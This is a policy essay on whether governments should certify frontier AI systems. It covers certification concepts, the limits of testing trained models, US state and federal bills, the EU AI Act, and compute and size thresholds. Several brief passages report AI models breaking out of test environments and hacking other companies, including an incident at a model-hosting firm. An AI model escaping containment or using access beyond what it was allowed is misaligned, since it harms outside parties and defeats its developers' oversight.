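# Mandatory Government Certification of AI Systems: Standards, Upgrades, Security and Who Should Run the Audits

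## What it means to certify software, and why AI is harder

Certification is a formal statement, based on evidence, that a named product, system or company meets a stated standard. People who cannot examine the evidence themselves rely on it. The United States began requiring it for civil aircraft with the Air Commerce Act of 1926, according to the National Academies, and governments now require some form of it for lifts, medical devices and many other things that can kill people when they fail. Mandatory government certification of artificial intelligence (AI) would require developers to show, before and after release, that their systems meet standards of safety and software quality, and the state would vouch for the checks. Recent AI laws borrow parts of this arrangement, but outsiders still check AI less rigorously than they check consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains,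 according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent audits of the leading AI companies.

### Five terms

Evaluation, audit, certification, accreditation and licensing are easy to confuse, and an ordinary passenger lift shows how they differ.

An evaluation tests what a thing can do or tends to do. For example, the EU's Lifts Directive (2014) requires an inspector to run a new lift empty and at maximum load, to cut the power and see whether the safety devices still work, and to load the car to 1.25 times its rated load. The inspector then looks for any distortion that could impair its use. These tests produce observations, but not a decision about whether the lift may carry passengers.

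In an audit, someone outside the development team checks whether a system or the company behind it meets a stated standard or its own claims. An audit can include tests, but the auditor also reads records and asks how people work. At a lift company, the auditor might look at how the firm trains its fitters and handles complaints.

If the evidence is good enough, the inspecting body issues a certificate for that particular lift, listing the examinations and tests it carried out. If it refuses, it must give detailed reasons and name the corrections it wants.

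Accreditation is official recognition that a person or body is competent and independent enough to certify others. In the EU, "notified bodies" have a comparable status. These are organisations that a member state has designated to assess products before they go on sale. The European Commission warns lift makers that voluntary certificates from anyone else have no value in checks by the authorities.

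Licensing makes it illegal to carry on an activity without permission. For example, section 7301 of California's Labor Code forbids operating a lift without a current permit posted on it. The body that issues the permit doesn't have to do the inspection. Under section 7315, an insurance company's inspector who holds the right certificate may examine the lift and file a report, and the state then issues the permit without charging for an inspection of its own.

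A law on AI can adopt any of these without the others. For example, a government laboratory could evaluate models without ever certifying one, and a licensing rule could grant a license to every company that completes the form.

### Who does the checking

The International Organization for Standardization's *Conformity assessment* (2020) sorts checks by who performs them. In a first-party check, the maker checks its own product, as when a lift installer tests the brakes. In a second-party check, the checker has a user's interest in the product, like an engineer whom a building's owner sends to inspect the lift before paying for it. In a third-party check, the checker is independent of the maker and has no user's interest in the product.

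ISO calls a check first-party even when a consultant does it, if the maker hires the consultant and controls the work. Brundage and colleagues report that AI developers usually give outside testers access to non-public information under one-off contracts, and that the developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the testers' work. Some of this external testing may therefore be closer to a first-party check. ISO also lists regulators who protect consumers as an example of second parties, because they represent users. On that reading, a government agency that tests a model is more like a customer than an independent third party.

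### The steps of a certification regime

Certification regimes for very different products tend to follow the same steps, starting with a standard. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes two kinds of standard, using a water pipe as an example. A performance standard sets the pressure the pipe must withstand and a way to test it. A design standard prescribes copper of a certain gauge and diameter, which rules out steel even if it works better. Carnahan and Phelps prefer performance standards where possible because they leave room for new designs.

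Next, the maker supplies evidence. In the EU, a lift installer gives the inspecting body the plan of the lift, the control circuit diagrams and the instructions. The law bars the body from demanding detailed plans that it does not need to verify the lift.

An assessor then examines the evidence and the product. European lift installers choose their own assessor, called a notified body, which might tempt them to look for a lenient one. The Lifts Directive makes this harder by requiring installers to declare in writing that they have not applied to another body, and to return to the same body after a refusal.

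A decision on certification follows the assessment. ISO treats reviewing the evidence, making the decision and issuing the certificate as separate acts, and adds that a certificate is not in itself a legal guarantee.

Surveillance begins once the product is in use. California inspects lifts every year, after any significant alteration, and when an owner returns one to service after a long shutdown, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Index of Frequently Asked Questions*. Other regimes sample products already on the market. Private certifiers of radio equipment in the United States, for instance, must retest devices they have already approved and report the results to the regulator each year.

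The last step is withdrawal. For an ordinary violation, a Californian inspector writes an order and gives the owner time to fix the problem. If the hazard is imminent, the inspector shuts the lift down immediately. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has similar power over manufacturers. Its *Production Approvals Questions* explains that a certificate to build aircraft lasts until the holder surrenders it or the regulator suspends or revokes it.

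### Approval before use, and self-certification with recall

A new type of aircraft needs government approval before it enters service. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the process into seven phases. The manufacturer briefs the agency and applies. The FAA then sets the "certification basis", the rules the design must meet, and can write special conditions for novel features that existing rules do not cover. For each rule, the manufacturer drafts a plan specifying the tests, analyses, inspections or simulations that will prove compliance. The FAA evaluates these plans and sets its criteria for accepting the results. It also audits the factory, inspects the prototypes, and authorises and oversees the official flight tests, though it delegates some of the inspection work. It issues a type certificate for the design only after these steps, and then a production certificate for manufacture.

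In the United States, by contrast, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the safety standards for cars but does not approve vehicles. According to NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2025), manufacturers certify their own cars, must exercise "reasonable care" in doing so, and attach a label to each car stating that it conforms. (ISO calls this a declaration and reserves "certification" for third parties.) *OVSC Mission* (2013) describes how NHTSA checks cars afterwards: it buys new ones from dealers, to get what a customer would get, and pays independent laboratories to test them. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect or a breach of a standard must tell NHTSA within five working days, then notify owners and fix the problem at its own expense. NHTSA can order a recall if the manufacturer does not act.

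The fall in road deaths gives self-certification some support. The Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety* reports that the fatality rate fell 80 per cent over six decades. But it credits new vehicle designs and automation as well as federal standards, and the figure cannot show how the country would have fared under advance approval.

Carnahan and Phelps give three conditions that favour accepting a maker's own declaration that its product complies, though not all need to hold at once: the consequences of a failure are low, suitable penalties exist for selling bad goods, and somebody can get the goods off the market. Car crashes have serious consequences, so the American system for cars relies on penalties and recalls. It also relies on the quality of its standards. The law requires each standard to be practicable and stated in objective terms, so the agency can buy a car,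 repeat the test and get a result that the maker will find hard to dispute. AI has few standards of that kind, which weakens the case for simply copying the rules for cars. Copying the rules for aircraft would run into the same problem even sooner, because a regulator cannot fix a certification basis without knowing what to require.

### Written code and trained models

Ordinary software suits certification fairly well. For example, a lift's control program may have to ensure that the motor never runs while the doors are open. A programmer has written lines of code to enforce this, and an assessor can find them. The assessor can trace every requirement to the lines that carry it out, and every line back to a requirement, which exposes code with no stated purpose. Tests can then run each branch of the program. Aviation software standards set out detailed rules for this work. Errors can still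 remain, because the requirements may be wrong and large programs contain many mistakes that are hard to find. But when something fails, an engineer can usually find the line responsible and change it.

A trained model has no such lines. Machine learning produces programs that "perform tasks without explicit instructions", according to *Taxonomy of Machine Learning and its Role in Developing AI Systems*, which Pham (2025) presented to aviation officials. Developers start with a large network of numbers, called weights, feed it examples, and let an algorithm adjust the weights to improve the outputs. After an enormous number of repetitions, the weights determine how the model turns any input into an output. People wrote the training program, and an assessor can read it, but nobody wrote the weights. Reading them one by one reveals almost nothing about whether the model will, say, give a stranger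 dangerous instructions. The FAA acknowledged in its *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications* that existing software assurance has no requirements for the part of a system that learns from data.

A mathematician can sometimes prove that the weights of a small network are safe. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes how researchers proved exact safety properties of a network for an airborne collision avoidance system. The problem is NP-complete, which means that for every known general method, the work can grow explosively as the network grows. *Bounding the Black Box* puts the practical limit at a few thousand neurons (the simple units that make up a network), far fewer than any modern language model has. The method also needs full access to the weights.

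Another approach is to try every input. For aviation, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) proposes dividing the range of inputs into a fine grid and checking the network at each valid point. A network that takes five sensor readings, each rounded to one of 100 values, has 100⁵, or ten billion, possible inputs, and a computer can check them all. But a language model that reads text in pieces from a vocabulary of 50,000 has 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, possible prompts of only 100 pieces. No computer will ever get through that many, and real prompts run much longer.

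That leaves testing a sample. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) describes testing as crucial but notes that it gives no formal guarantee and may miss rare events. If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent test, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives *p* of roughly 3/*n*. So after 30,000 tests without a failure, an assessor can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about one in 10,000. A service that handles 100 million requests a day could still fail 10,000 times daily. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which they don't when somebody is searching for inputs that make the model misbehave.

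Some engineers think the difficulty is overstated. Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, a trade article on AI in aviation, quotes an interviewee named Ford who sees no need to reinvent assurance. Ford thinks an assessor should verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether a neural network or conventional code produces it. That is a good argument for a component with one job, such as a runway detector, because an assessor who knows what it should do can measure how often it does it. But a general-purpose model has no finite list of features to verify, and for many things people want from it, such as not helping a criminal, nobody has written a requirement precise enough to check. Easier proofs would not remove that difficulty, since a proof needs an exact statement to prove.

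Brundage and colleagues say internal evaluation falls short partly because developers have a limited ability to understand and anticipate the risks of their own systems. They point out that British and American government testers found safety problems in pre-release testing, which the developers then fixed. Some systems also keep changing in use. Military & Aerospace Electronics reports in *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* that the FAA therefore separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting and may become less safe than it was when assessed.

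### Model, product and company

A certificate has to state what it covers, and in AI it could cover at least three things: the model, meaning the trained weights; the product built on the model; or the company that runs both. The product, such as a chatbot or coding assistant, adds standing instructions, filters, and often tools that let the model act.

Aviation has certificates at comparable levels. According to Cianciolo in the magazine *FAA Safety Briefing*, a type certificate covers a design, a production certificate covers a manufacturer's ability to build aircraft that match the design, and an airworthiness certificate covers a single aircraft, which must match its design and be in a condition for safe operation. The parallel is loose because every copy of a model's weights is identical, so there is little point in certifying that an AI company can make faithful copies. A company certificate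 would instead cover matters such as how the firm tests its models, protects the weights from theft and decides that a release is safe.

Certifying the model is efficient because one model may underlie thousands of products, and a repair to it reaches all of them. But a model that is harmless in a chat window may do damage once a product gives it a company's email account and the ability to make payments. Carnahan and Phelps illustrate the general point with a coffee pot. A standard that covers only the cord, and not the heating element, cannot establish that the pot is electrically safe. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of mistake an abstraction error. They want auditors to look at the whole company, partly because a developer can run a powerful model internally without selling it, and a rule about products on the market would not cover that model.

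Company certificates have their own weakness, because a firm with excellent procedures can still make a bad product. European lift law addresses this by checking more than one thing. An installer who takes the final-inspection route must show either that the lift matches an approved type or that it was designed and manufactured under an approved quality system. In both cases, a notified body also tests the finished lift.

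## Whether certification should be compulsory

As of December 2026, no law in force in the United States or the European Union requires developers of general-purpose AI models to have them certified before release. Legislators have mostly required disclosure instead. Companies must report serious incidents and publish a document describing how they manage severe risks. One American state has also ordered yearly outside audits, and a bill in Congress would require audits nationally.

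### The law in December 2026

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. A large developer must publish a safety framework (its written rules for assessing and reducing severe risks) and report serious incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that because companies hold much of the relevant expertise, the law relies on them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies power to check their claims.

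New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows the same pattern. Neither law requires an outside audit. Illinois's SB 315 requires an independent audit every year and sets rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*. A developer in Illinois must also publish a report before it deploys a new or modified frontier model but, unlike an aircraft manufacturer, does not have to wait for approval.

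These laws passed partly because they required little that was new. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that match industry practice became law.

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must evaluate them, reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The Act requires conformity assessment, the kind of procedure that lift installers go through, only for "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants. Most makers of these systems may do the assessment themselves. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that its safety laws already cover.

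Testing before release remains voluntary under US federal policy. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 provides for a government review of up to 30 days before a model comes out, but a developer may decline it.

### The bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. Its duties increase with the developer's size and include risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The government would license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to do the checking. According to Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, they would judge whether each very large developer has a framework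 that is adequate to reduce catastrophic risk if followed properly. This would be closer to certifying the company than certifying a model.

The FRONTIER Act defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) gives a threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have materially contributed by giving help not otherwise publicly available with a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

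LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November and promised the full text later.

On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a competing proposal, the SAFE AI Act, which would also require safety frameworks and incident reports. It adds civil penalties and a targeted emergency power to stop dangerous models, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Maloy says the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work. The sponsors are still asking experts for comments and have not published the bill's text.

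An older Senate bill, S. 2938 of 2025, comes nearest to full certification. It would require developers of the largest models to join a federal testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill's Senate text then calls for a plan, based on the test results, that recommends standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. Testing first has some merit, because a government that has tested models for a year or two knows more about what it could accurately certify.

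### Federal override of state law

The FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act differ most on what happens to the state laws. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development of" AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the ban could displace all three state frontier laws, but would not affect rules on deployed products such as companion chatbots. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call, in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". LawAI, a legal research group, called the draft the best federal attempt so far but advised Congress not to pass it without a narrower override of state laws and stronger federal powers.

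The July bill would still override state laws, but only on transparency, auditing and reporting of catastrophic risk. Its sponsors want to avoid a "fifty-state patchwork". The SAFE AI Act would instead set a minimum standard that states could exceed.

The patchwork of state laws is small so far. Three states have frontier laws, and Ziosi points out that SB 53 inspired the other two, so a company that complies with Illinois's law already meets most of California's requirements. The objection would be stronger if states began to require incompatible tests, or if ten of them each wanted to approve a model before release. A federal override is easier to justify when the federal duty is at least as strict as the state duty and already in operation. Otherwise, Illinois could lose its compulsory audits before any federally licensed verifier had started work.

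### The case for compulsion

Under a voluntary scheme, the public learns least about the companies that most need checking. A developer who expects a good result has reason to volunteer, while one who expects a bad result can decline, or leave after seeing a draft of the findings. Executive Order 14409 has this weakness, as does NIST's risk-management framework, which the Transparency Coalition describes as entirely voluntary and still the only generally recognised one. Nicholas Garcia of the consumer group Public Knowledge concludes that the frontier needs "real rules, not voluntary guardrails", in a passage Trahan's office quotes in *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*.

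Competition gives companies a further reason to release early. Suppose that two companies have models ready, and that another month of testing would cost either of them $300 million in lost customers if it waited alone, but almost nothing if both waited. Each might prefer that both wait and still release at once, for fear that the other will. A rule that makes both wait removes that risk. In September 2026 the three state laws' lead authors complained, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), of companies' "rush to build" very capable systems before solving the safety problems, and asked the companies to coordinate. But a promise to coordinate is also voluntary, and it may create legal problems. Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that competitors who share even safety information risk breaking antitrust law.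 An agreement among them to delay products would presumably be riskier.

The harm can also fall on people who never dealt with the developer. A customer can ask for test results, negotiate or buy elsewhere, but a hospital attacked with somebody else's AI model cannot. Jacobs says that companies' models have already broken out of test environments and hacked other companies' systems. Representative Erin Houchin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, cited a breakout from the week the bill was introduced. These incidents weaken the argument that market pressure will be enough, because the injured party was not buying the model.

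Lawsuits could make developers pay for such harm afterwards, but they have limits. Ball reports that only about half of the money awarded in American injury litigation reaches the victims, and very few cases go to trial and produce a precedent. A company also cannot pay more than it is worth. If a model caused $500 billion of damage and its maker was worth $100 billion, the maker would bear at most a fifth of the loss, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it too little reason to be careful.

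These arguments support compulsory outside audits better than they support compulsory approval. Compulsory audits would cover companies that would not volunteer, and would remove part of the advantage of rushing a release. Requiring approval before release would reduce that advantage further, but regulators would need a standard for refusing approval, and AI still has few of those. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes one in which federal agencies would sort models into hazard levels with required safeguards for each, as the Department of Energy does for nuclear facilities, and publish the levels within six months. That deadline is optimistic, and a model's hazards are harder to measure than a nuclear facility's because inspectors can test only a sample of the model's behaviour, whereas they can weigh plutonium directly.

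### Who backs it

Several of the companies that such a law would bind now support one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, backed compulsory rules in June 2026. He went further in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. OpenAI also backed compulsory rules in a June policy blueprint. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposes a scheme that would start as voluntary and later become mandatory. A voluntary start would let assessors practice on cooperative companies before dealing with an unwilling one, but a firm date for the change would be important, because companies could otherwise take credit for volunteering indefinitely.

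Support in principle does not settle the details, as a leaked Anthropic draft bill showed in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the draft made outside evaluation compulsory but let evaluators certify themselves. It also overrode state frontier AI laws and gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or for a safe model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Hashim approves of the draft's provisions on company security and on models that escape containment. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs called the override's wording "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

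### The case against

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. An audit that costs $5 million takes 0.05% of revenue from a company with $10 billion in revenue, but 25% from a rival with $20 million. Large companies may therefore welcome a rule that burdens their smaller rivals far more than it burdens them. The usual answer is to exempt the smaller companies. The FRONTIER Act reserves its heaviest duties for a top tier, which *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, estimates at roughly five companies.

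The exemption deals with the cost of an audit, but large companies could still influence the rules. Ball argues that regulators of a complicated industry tend to defer to the firms they regulate, even without corruption, because the firms know more. The leaked draft suggests how this might work, since its weak points would have made things easier for Anthropic and every other large developer. Weak rules that favor large developers are a different danger from strict rules that shut out newcomers, but both are forms of capture. A legislature that suspects either should be wary of adopting a company's draft, but that is no reason to prefer the present arrangement, in which the companies write their own safety frameworks.

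Ball worries that a central regulator would give teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies, all of whom could lose business to AI, a single place to lobby for restrictions. The regulator might, for instance, come under pressure to require that a licensed professional review every legal document an AI system drafts. A narrow mandate is a reasonable protection, because an agency that may act only on risks of mass death or billion-dollar damage would have no authority to impose such a rule.

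Rules can also become outdated. Ball says that several legal definitions of a frontier model were written when developers improved models mainly by using more computing power in initial training, and that these definitions failed to cover the "reasoning" models that came next. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that lawmakers should begin by requiring companies to disclose what they do, because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up. King replies that the FRONTIER Act avoids fixing detailed technical standards in law and leaves the judgement to licensed verifiers, who can revise their methods as models change. This is a good but incomplete answer, because it moves the problem to the verifiers, who need some shared idea of "adequate" if two of them are to reach the same verdict on the same company. A mandate can also become outdated if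 it is badly drafted. S. 2938 would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition of the systems it covers, but Congress would have to approve the change by joint resolution.

Ziosi describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may entrench a bad policy, and one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. A duty to test and disclose fits that situation fairly well, because it produces the evidence needed for a stricter rule and is easy to repeal.

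The objection that the state lacks expertise is harder to dismiss. Ball points to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls on AI chips. Both parties support its mission, yet Congress has left it short of money and dependent on old computer systems. A certification agency could have the same problems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds this weakness in a proposal to send every frontier model before release to CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tests advanced models. The centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The requirement's strength would therefore depend on the centre's staffing, and if the centre were underfunded, models would be released by default without a completed review.

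The same review counts roughly five frontier companies and suggests that the government could assess them itself, perhaps faster and more independently than private assessors who would have to start from nothing. Ball concedes that the British and American AI safety institutes have, by most accounts, hired capable people. A few hundred specialists could watch five companies, but not every business that builds a product on their models, so the objection is much stronger against a broad mandate than against a narrow one.

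Finally, some developers are beyond a government's reach. A foreign company may ignore an American rule, and anybody who has downloaded a model's weights can strip out its safeguards. A government can ban the sale of uncertified services to its citizens, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied. Compulsory certification will not prevent every dangerous model from spreading, and its supporters should say so. But Ball, who is sceptical of a central regulator, gives a reason to check the leading companies anyway. They usually develop new capabilities first, so testing their models shows the government what many more people will soon have. This is useful even if copies follow within months, because banks and hospitals can use that time to repair their defences.

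### Opt-in certification with protection from lawsuits

Ball proposes a middle course in which a government commission would license several competing private bodies, each with its own safety and security standards. A developer could choose one, undergo a yearly audit and receive a certificate. In return, people harmed by a user's misuse of the model could not sue the developer for damages. A developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent would lose this protection.

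Developers might shop for the most lenient private certifier. To deter this, Ball proposes that if the commission found a certifier negligent and revoked its licence, every company it had certified would lose its protection, including those that had done nothing wrong. Careful developers would then have good reason to avoid a lax certifier. But the commission might hesitate to revoke a licence if doing so would expose half the industry to lawsuits.

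The scheme works only if developers find the protection from liability worth the cost of certification. Let *p* be the yearly chance that a court holds a developer liable for misuse, *L* the damages, and *c* the yearly cost of certification. A company that cares only about its average costs joins if *pL* is greater than *c*. With a chance of 1 per cent and damages of $2 billion, the protection is worth $20 million a year, which would pay for a thorough audit. But if the certifier asked for more work on a model expected to bring in $10 million a day of new business, a two-day delay would cancel the gain. Ball also suggests that legislators could limit the full protection to incidents with less than $500 million in property damage. At that limit, the same chance of liability makes the protection worth at most $5 million a year.

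The numbers are invented, and real companies may value protection more than the formula implies because they dislike uncertainty. Ball recalls the American insurance crisis of the 1980s, when makers of vaccines and aeroplanes could not afford insurance, or sometimes could not get it at all, because nobody could predict what juries would award. A developer in that position might pay well over $20 million a year for a predictable rule. So the reward depends heavily on how much developers have to fear from the courts, which nobody yet knows for AI. Ball accepts that some companies might stay out if the protection were weaker, with courts presuming that a certified developer had taken reasonable care but letting a plaintiff prove otherwise.

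The protection also covers only misuse by customers, not the harm that alarmed Congress in 2026. If a model escapes from the developer's own test environment and attacks another company, the developer remains liable with or without a certificate. Ball is surely right to leave that liability in place, but a company worried mainly about escapes therefore gains little by joining. Opt-in certification might work well as a trial run for auditors, but it would not reach the developers a compulsory rule is meant for, which are confident, in a hurry and willing to risk a lawsuit.

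Two California laws regulate AI auditors but leave developers free to decide whether to hire one. As first introduced, SB 813 would have had the Attorney General designate private bodies, for renewable three-year terms, to set safety standards and certify AI models, according to BillTrack50's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed a later version in September 2026, which the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, called the first framework of its kind in the nation. The signed law directs a state agency to convene working groups that will draw up standards and procedures for verifiers. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors and forbids anyone not on it to offer an AI audit.

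## Which developers, models and uses the rules should cover

The case for mandatory certification is strongest for a few companies whose models could cause a catastrophe, so a law needs a test that covers those companies and exempts most other software. Legislators have tried tests based on how much computing power was used to train the model, how big the developer is, and what people use the system for.

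### Computing power

The total number of additions and multiplications used to train a model is a rough guide to how capable it will be. A developer can estimate this total before training starts, so it knows in advance whether a law will apply. The FRONTIER Act, pending in the House, sets its threshold at more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the bill's text on Representative Lori Trahan's House website, the total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for success), so a developer can't avoid the threshold by ending the first run early and continuing training later. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth as many. Anthropic (2026) proposed the same figure to Congress in its *Advanced AI Framework*.

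Outsiders cannot see how many operations a company used to train a model, and companies usually keep the number secret for competitive reasons. The FRONTIER Act would make large developers file a yearly statement naming their offices, owners and contacts, but the bill does not list the number of training operations among the statement's contents. Unless officials add that question, they will mostly have to take a company's word for which of its models are covered.

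### How a compute line ages

Developers keep finding better algorithms and data, so a given level of ability takes fewer operations each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations now would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. By then, a developer could match the models the law was written for with less than 3 per cent of the computation, and the law would not apply to it.

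Starting from 10²⁵ instead of 10²⁶ delays the problem by only about 15 months (6ᵗ = 10 gives *t* ≈ 1.3 years). Sixfold is an average across many tests, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous ability could fall faster or more slowly. The average may also be rising. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. If efficiency gains came twice as fast, the two-year figure would be reached in one year.

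There is already evidence that the compute threshold is becoming outdated. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year were trained with less than 10²⁶ operations (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*). Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said some of them had advanced the frontier of capability (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). The totals include reinforcement learning (backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, LessWrong forum, 2026), so they are roughly comparable with totals counted the bill's way.

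A threshold of 10²⁶ may still cover some dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replied in the same thread that the disclosure is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models having used more than that. But McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had left out a serious event, the Hugging Face incident, in which unreleased AI models hacked a company that hosts other people's models. McCandlish also expects a threshold of 10²⁵ to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. That is weak evidence against the suspicion that the proposal is self-serving.

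The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. At least every two years, they would have to decide whether "an increase is warranted". This is odd, because the same clause requires them to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower the thresholds.

There is a case for a threshold that can only go up. As chips get cheaper, ordinary companies will train models that once only giants could afford, and Congress may not want an agency to extend its own reach to hundreds of them. Defences also improve, so a hacking ability that is alarming in 2026 may do little harm in 2028 if hospitals and banks have fixed the flaws it exploits. But some abilities, such as helping an amateur make a dangerous virus, stay dangerous however many models have them. A power to move the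 threshold in either direction, with public notice and court review, would handle both cases. The EU's AI Act comes close to this, because the European Commission can amend the threshold as technology changes and can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. Anthropic wants a review every year, which makes more sense than every two years if efficiency improves 36-fold in that time.

Rules could cover models based on what they can do instead of how much computing power they use. Anthropic suggests that such a capability threshold may eventually make sense. But nobody knows whether a model meets the threshold until someone tests it, and a developer that wants to avoid the rules has a reason not to test thoroughly. Regulators could address this by requiring every developer above a low compute threshold to run a short set of standard tests, then using the results to decide which developers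 have heavier duties.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed voluntary limits based on another measure, pretraining loss. Companies would not cross these limits until they could monitor their models well enough. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls it an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. It does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, so two models with the same loss could have very different abilities.

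### Company size

The FRONTIER Act sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of the ones below it.

| Tier | Who belongs | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model above 10²⁶ operations | Public report with each new frontier model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Over the past 36 months, also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Published safety framework; yearly outside audit; registration; regular summaries of risks from internal use |
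| Very large | The same test, at $5 billion and $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

Affiliates count towards the totals, so a company cannot drop to a lower tier by moving its researchers into a subsidiary. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor, defends the tiers by saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Anthropic has similarly argued for sparing start-ups whose models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

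Anthropic's own proposal has a single tier. It would cover developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Spending $1 billion a year comes to $3 billion over 36 months, which falls between the thresholds for the bill's two upper tiers.

Whether a developer must meet both the revenue and spending tests, or only one, may matter more than the amounts. A laboratory could raise $4 billion from investors, spend all of it within three years on a model above 10²⁶ operations, and sell nothing. Anthropic's test would cover it on spending alone. The FRONTIER Act would leave it in the bottom tier because it has no revenue, so it would need no safety framework or audit, and would owe no public report until it released something. Congress could fix this by making the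 spending test sufficient by itself.

Size tests become outdated for the same reason that compute thresholds do. If a training run costs $200 million today and training efficiency improves sixfold each year, the same ability would cost about $5.6 million in two years, even if chips got no cheaper. A company of thirty people could then build it without coming near any of the bill's financial thresholds. Hardly any small company can afford to build the most capable models now, so a size test exempts many harmless developers and few dangerous ones, but that will be less true each year.

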